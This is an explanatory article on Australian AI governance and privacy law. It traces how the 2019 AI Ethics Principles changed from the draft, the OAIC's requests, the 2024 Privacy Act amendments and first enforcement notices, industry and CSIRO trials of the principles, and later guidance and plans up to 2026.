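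The Australian duty covers more decisions in one respect. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* points out that it is not limited to AI or fully automated decisions and may apply even where a person makes the final decision. A company cannot necessarily avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

But the amendments did not change APP 5. An APP 5 notice goes to the people concerned, but they have to find a privacy policy themselves. The new duty therefore depends heavily on people managing their own privacy, which the OAIC had said was not enough without accountability. The duty may still help regulators, journalists and consumer groups, who are more likely than a rental applicant to read the policy closely.

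A right to erasure has been more controversial. The Attorney-General's Department recommended a qualified right in its review of the Privacy Act, which the government released in 2023. According to an OAIC briefing document, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, advised against such a right in an August 2025 interim report. The commission also proposed that organisations could choose to meet their privacy obligations through a "best interests" test.

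The department's review also recommended that organisations handle personal information only in ways that are "fair and reasonable" in the circumstances, whether or not the person has consented. This would be a substantial change for AI. Suppose a betting company has its customers' consent to analyse their accounts, and trains a model to find those least able to stop gambling so that it can send them offers. At present, a dispute about the model might depend on the wording of the consent. Under the proposed test, the company would also have to justify using the information this way.

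The government's exposure draft of the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026 revisits erasure as well as fair and reasonable handling. It is still a draft, so organisations do not yet have to comply with it.

None of this shows that the 2019 submission caused the reforms. The OAIC had already recommended a review in its submission to the digital platforms inquiry, and the competition regulator called for changes to privacy law in the inquiry's final report.

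### The first notices under the new powers

The 2024 amendments also gave the OAIC quicker ways to enforce some duties. In 2019 it had to go to court for any fine. It can now issue an infringement notice for certain breaches, including some failures in a privacy policy, and the organisation can pay the penalty instead of going to court. The OAIC can also issue a compliance notice setting out what an organisation must do to fix a breach. For serious cases that reach court, Parliament had already raised the maximum penalty for a company in 2022, from $2.22 million to at least $50 million.

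The OAIC began with a sweep of privacy policies in January 2026. According to Maddocks' *A clean sweep* (2025), it planned to examine 60 organisations in six sectors that collect information in person, including pharmacies and property businesses. To explain the sweep, Kind said in the OAIC's *Privacy compliance sweep to put privacy policies under the spotlight* that people asked for their information in person often don't know enough to make an informed decision, a reason similar to the OAIC's argument in 2019.

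On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices. It found fairly ordinary faults in the sweep. Crotty (2026), in *Agencies on notice as privacy watchdog cracks down on personal data handling*, reported that some businesses used vague or legalistic language. One real estate agent's policy referred to collecting information through conversations with its representatives but did not mention that it did so at open houses.

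These cases suggest how the OAIC might enforce the new disclosure duty, although they did not concern AI. If the rental website's privacy policy didn't mention its scoring software, the OAIC could review the policy and require the company to correct it. The woman might then learn how the company assesses applicants, but the correction would not give her another chance at the flat.

Kind told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that the office was "willing and able to take strong and swift action" in cases that were serious enough, as reported in IAPP's *OAIC's privacy sweep highlights new enforcement powers, in-person data collection concerns*. Its capacity to do so is less certain, because changes to money-laundering law were due to bring roughly 120,000 more entities under the Privacy Act from July 2026, and the OAIC noted that it had received no extra funding to regulate them.

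## The eight AI Ethics Principles that followed

The industry minister, Karen Andrews, launched the AI Ethics Principles on 7 November 2019. There were again eight principles, but the department replaced the long discussion paper with a short explanation of each, so there was no revised paper in which to make the OAIC's corrections.

The department had received 130 written responses. The CMO trade press report *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial* described the respondents as largely supportive of a principles-based approach. They also wanted more on security, practical guidance on applying the principles, and consideration of extra regulation.

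Andrews said in *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles* that five companies had agreed to test the principles: the banks NAB and Commonwealth Bank, the telecommunications company Telstra, Microsoft, and Flamingo AI, which made AI assistant software. Andrews also said the principles were voluntary and complemented existing obligations and regulations.

### What changed between April and November

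The table matches each draft principle with its closest successor.

| Draft, April 2019 | Final, November 2019 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Generates net benefits | Human, social and environmental wellbeing | Adds society and the environment, but no longer requires benefits to exceed costs |
| Do no harm | Human-centred values; reliability and safety | Replaces a general rule against harm with respect for rights and autonomy, and with safety measures in proportion to the risk |
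| Regulatory and legal compliance | None | No longer a principle of its own |
| Privacy protection | Privacy protection and security | Moves from confidentiality and breaches to privacy rights, data protection and security |
| Fairness | Fairness | Adds inclusion and accessibility, and drops the reference to training data |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Covers significant effects on people and direct dealings with an AI system |
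| Contestability | Contestability | Adds communities, groups and the environment, but covers only significant effects |
| Accountability | Accountability | Adds human oversight |

The first change would affect, for example, a warehouse company that uses AI to set shifts, which saves money but leaves its staff with unpredictable hours. The draft would have required the company to show that the benefits to people outweighed the costs. Under the final principle, the system need only benefit individuals, society and the environment. The explanation adds that a company should account for both positive and negative effects, but it includes no test for comparing them.

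The language also softened from "must", which seven of the eight draft principles used, to "should", which all eight final principles use. The change had no legal effect because neither list was binding, but "should" is probably more accurate for a voluntary guide.

The draft contestability principle covered any algorithm that affected a person. The final version applies only when the effect is significant, and what counts as significant depends on context, so a company has some room to decide that nobody needs an appeal. If software rejected a woman's application for a rental flat, she would presumably qualify. The explanation of the final principle would then entitle her to more than the draft did, because it calls for enough access to the algorithm's information and inferences to make a challenge effective.

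Information Age's *AI ethics framework being put to the test*, published by the Australian Computer Society, noted that the draft had been more direct about net benefits, harm and compliance with regulation. The department described the revision only in general terms, without explaining any particular change. In a postscript added to Salinger Privacy's joint submission in November 2019, Anna Johnston quoted the department's account that it had analysed the submissions and consulted experts from business, academia and community groups. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), the page that sets out the final text, gives no reason for dropping legal compliance. The department may have thought the principle redundant, since companies have to obey the law anyway.

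The explanations of other principles still refer to some legal requirements. Under the fairness principle, organisations should take measures to ensure that AI decisions comply with anti-discrimination law. Under the human-centred values principle, organisations may interfere with certain human rights only where this is reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Under the accountability principle, systems that significantly affect a person's rights should undergo external review, and independent oversight bodies should receive accurate and complete information. The OAIC is one such body for personal information, but the department did not name it or any other regulator.

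### The privacy principle and the OAIC's requests

Under the final version of the privacy principle, an AI system should "respect and uphold privacy rights and data protection" throughout its lifecycle and keep data secure. The draft had covered only confidentiality and breaches. The broader wording addresses part of the OAIC's complaint that the framework treated computer security as the way to protect privacy.

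The explanation also calls for proper governance of all data that a system uses or generates, including its outputs as well as its training data. It asks organisations to check that the inferences a system draws from data are sound, and to keep checking. For example, if a pharmacy's software infers from purchases that a customer is pregnant, the pharmacy should have good grounds for relying on that inference. The rest covers security, including resistance to adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave.

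The OAIC's main request was for a full explanation of how privacy law applies, and the department did not provide one. The privacy principle and its explanation do not mention the Privacy Act or use the term "personal information". They also do not cover the limits on collecting information, the stronger protection for sensitive information, consent, or the use of old records for a new purpose. The discussion paper's mistakes about consent and data breaches are gone, but only because the department removed the whole subject.

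The privacy protection and security principle would give limited help to an electricity retailer that wanted to train a model on ten years of customer complaints. The retailer would learn that it should manage the data properly, consider anonymising it and protect it from attackers, but not that it first had to check whether the law allowed it to use the complaints for training.

It is also hard to credit the OAIC with the improvements. Salinger Privacy had objected to the draft on similar grounds in its submission, calling confidentiality only "a sliver" of what privacy law covers. The Communications Alliance, a telecommunications industry group, had asked for a separate principle on security, according to Computerworld's *Banks, Telstra and Microsoft sign up for AI ethics ‘trial’*. The principles Australia had endorsed at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in May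 2019 also had headings on wellbeing, human-centred values and safety. "Data protection" is the European term, whereas the OAIC had asked for the language of the Australian Act. The final text resembles the OAIC's submission in places, but the department did not credit any one respondent in its account of the revision.

### The critics and the government's reply

Johnston thought the final principles were no better than the draft. In her postscript she called them "motherhood statements" and said the department had responded to criticism by backing away from the law and from hard ethical questions. She complained that the new text treated anonymisation as the fix for everything, as the discussion paper had treated consent. She also reported that the department had not contacted anyone who wrote the joint submission.

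Her strongest point is that the principles do not cover whether developers should use personal data to train AI. She was less fair elsewhere. The explanation includes anonymisation as an example, alongside data governance and checks on inferences. Under the second principle, AI systems should respect human autonomy, yet she also wrote that the principles did not begin to consider it.

Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, told the technology news site InnovationAus that the launch was "a PR move" and would not change what businesses did. He thought the terms were too vague and pointed out that no company would admit to harming society. This is a good objection to the wellbeing principle, which almost any company could claim to meet. It works less well against the contestability principle, because a company either has a process for challenging decisions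 or does not.

Andrews argued that the principles set shared expectations and would help the public trust AI. Jane Hume, the digital economy minister, gave a fuller defence in a 2021 speech to the Committee for Economic Development of Australia, a think tank. InnovationAus reported that Hume wanted industry to adopt the principles voluntarily and was reluctant to regulate technology before the government could see how people would use it. She also thought that privacy laws, consumer laws and the Privacy Commissioner already provided guardrails.

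Hume's argument relies on companies knowing what those laws require, which is why the OAIC had wanted the framework to explain them. Hume also said the principles contained nothing people would feel uncomfortable with and nothing "particularly onerous", a remark that could support Shetler's position.

The department's consultation material included a statement that new rules should come only where there were "clear regulatory gaps" that the market had failed to fill, according to Private Sector – Public World's *If society seeks or needs responsible development and use of AI technologies*, a blog post by one of the respondents. The blogger read this as the government's position and called it close to an abdication of responsibility, because by the time anyone could prove a market failure it would be too late to draft laws. The statement may have summarised what respondents wanted, since CMO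 also listed supplementary regulation among their requests. Either way, the government did not propose a law to enforce the principles.

### What the trial found

The government published lessons from the trial in 2021. CommBank's *Making AI fit for purpose* (2021) summarised them from a participant's point of view. Companies that bought AI accepted that they could not outsource responsibility for its ethics, but they depended on the seller to tell them how a model made decisions, what data it was trained on and where it might not work. Sellers found it difficult to manage the effects of a system once a customer controlled it. Participants also found some principles harder to apply than others, and gave fairness as an example because it is difficult to measure.

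Commonwealth Bank used the principles in designing Bill Sense, an app feature that predicts customers' bills, according to CommBank (2021). The bank counted six organisations in the trial, one more than Andrews had announced.

NAB's case is more informative about privacy. The bank tested a service from OCR Labs that compared a customer's face with the photo on an identity document. iTnews' *NAB pilots facial recognition for identity verification* reported that the system passed any request it could not verify to a banker instead of rejecting the customer. NAB could also stop OCR Labs from reusing the images, and said it used personal information only for purposes the customer had approved.

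In its case study, the government called this "a fairly low-risk use of AI". That seems generous, because face matching usually involves sensitive biometric information. But the limits on reuse were sensible, and closer to the Act's rules on new purposes than to anything in the ethics principle.

The trial can't show whether the principles improved behaviour in general. The companies volunteered, they were mostly large, and nobody compared them with similar companies outside the trial. CEDA's *AI Principles to Practice* (2022), based on workshops with its members in late 2021 and early 2022, found that organisations were still struggling with much the same problems as the trial participants. Many left AI ethics to their technology teams. Among workshop participants, 88 per cent said that trust and consumer confidence in AI would be a high or very high priority in future, but only 12 per cent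 said it already was. Google and IBM supported the project, which also relied on what members said about themselves.

### How CSIRO scientists applied the principles

CSIRO, the agency behind the discussion paper, produced a more detailed study. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2023), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. Three of the study's researchers had also worked on the discussion paper. Participants received a summary of the eight principles before their interviews, which lasted a median of 37 minutes. The interviewers asked participants which three or four principles were most relevant to their work, how those principles arose and what they did about them.

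Privacy and security came up in 17 of the 21 interviews, behind reliability and safety (19) and transparency and explainability (18). Contestability came up in eight and human-centred values in three. These figures count mentions and do not measure how well participants followed each principle, since a scientist who models the weather, for example, may have no reason to discuss contestability.

The participants described several technical ways to protect privacy. Federated learning trains a shared model on data held in different places, so research institutions can work together on genomes without handing them over. Differential privacy adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. Adding noise and removing identifying details can both make a model less useful, and one participant called this trade-off "the real challenge that we are always dealing with". Some participants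 avoided the problem by choosing data that raised no privacy concerns.

Participants also mentioned other safeguards, namely approval from human research ethics committees, privacy impact assessments, and clients' requirements that the work stay on their own servers. One participant objected to passing data to third parties without explicit agreement: "If somebody else wants my data they should ask me."

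These scientists were therefore dealing with consent and reuse even though the principle mentioned neither. Committees, clients and the need to keep data providers' trust seem to have prompted much of this. A small software company might face none of these pressures, so the results may not apply outside CSIRO. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only one organisation and had not chosen the participants at random.

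### Newer guidance and the proposed standards

Governments made the privacy principle more specific when they applied it to themselves. The Australian, state and territory governments' joint *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) lists practices under each of the eight principles. Under privacy, the governments undertook to comply with the law on consent, collection, storage, use, disclosure and retention of personal information. They suggested telling people when an agency uses their information for a secondary purpose such as training AI. Agencies should also assess whether each use of personal information is necessary, reasonable and proportionate.

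This is much closer to what the OAIC had requested, and it recommends privacy by design and privacy impact assessments. It still does not explain each of the Australian Privacy Principles, partly because state agencies follow different privacy laws. It also covers only governments, not businesses such as banks or app developers.

Later in 2024, the government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard for business, which took effect immediately, and separately proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out three ways to make the guardrails binding: adding them to existing laws, passing a framework law to adapt those laws, or creating a new AI Act.

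On 21 October 2025 the department published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which simplified the voluntary standard and the ethics principles into six practices for industry. The practices cover accountability, impacts, risk management, sharing information, testing and human control. The department now describes the eight principles in the past tense. The new guidance is also voluntary, so a company's privacy duties still come from the Privacy Act.

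The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan*, released in December 2025, made existing law "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Regulators would stay responsible for AI in their own areas, with technical advice from a new AI Safety Institute. The Attorney-General would lead work on updating the Privacy Act. The plan's measures for reducing harm and promoting responsible practice did not include the ten mandatory guardrails.

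This is close to the OAIC's position in 2019. The plan also promised to clarify how existing laws apply to AI, which was the OAIC's central request, but the plan's examples were workplace, consumer protection, product liability and competition laws. It mentioned privacy law separately, as something to modernise.

The government announced some binding rules in July 2026, but on different subjects. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, described the "Australian Standards for AI". Large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full share of connection costs, reduce their power use when the grid needed it and be as water efficient as possible. The ministers also promised that companies would not be able to train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. They expected to legislate the standards in early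 2027.

The announcement did not mention privacy or the ethics principles. A company that trained a model on customer complaints would therefore have no new privacy duties under the standards as announced, even if the data centre it used had to meet strict rules on electricity and water.

Privacy came up a week later in a separate list of AI safety priorities. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, reported that ministers planned to consult on a second round of privacy law reform, introduce a digital duty of care, and create a framework to regulate the government's own automated decisions. Fraser welcomed the renewed activity but questioned whether the plan was coherent.
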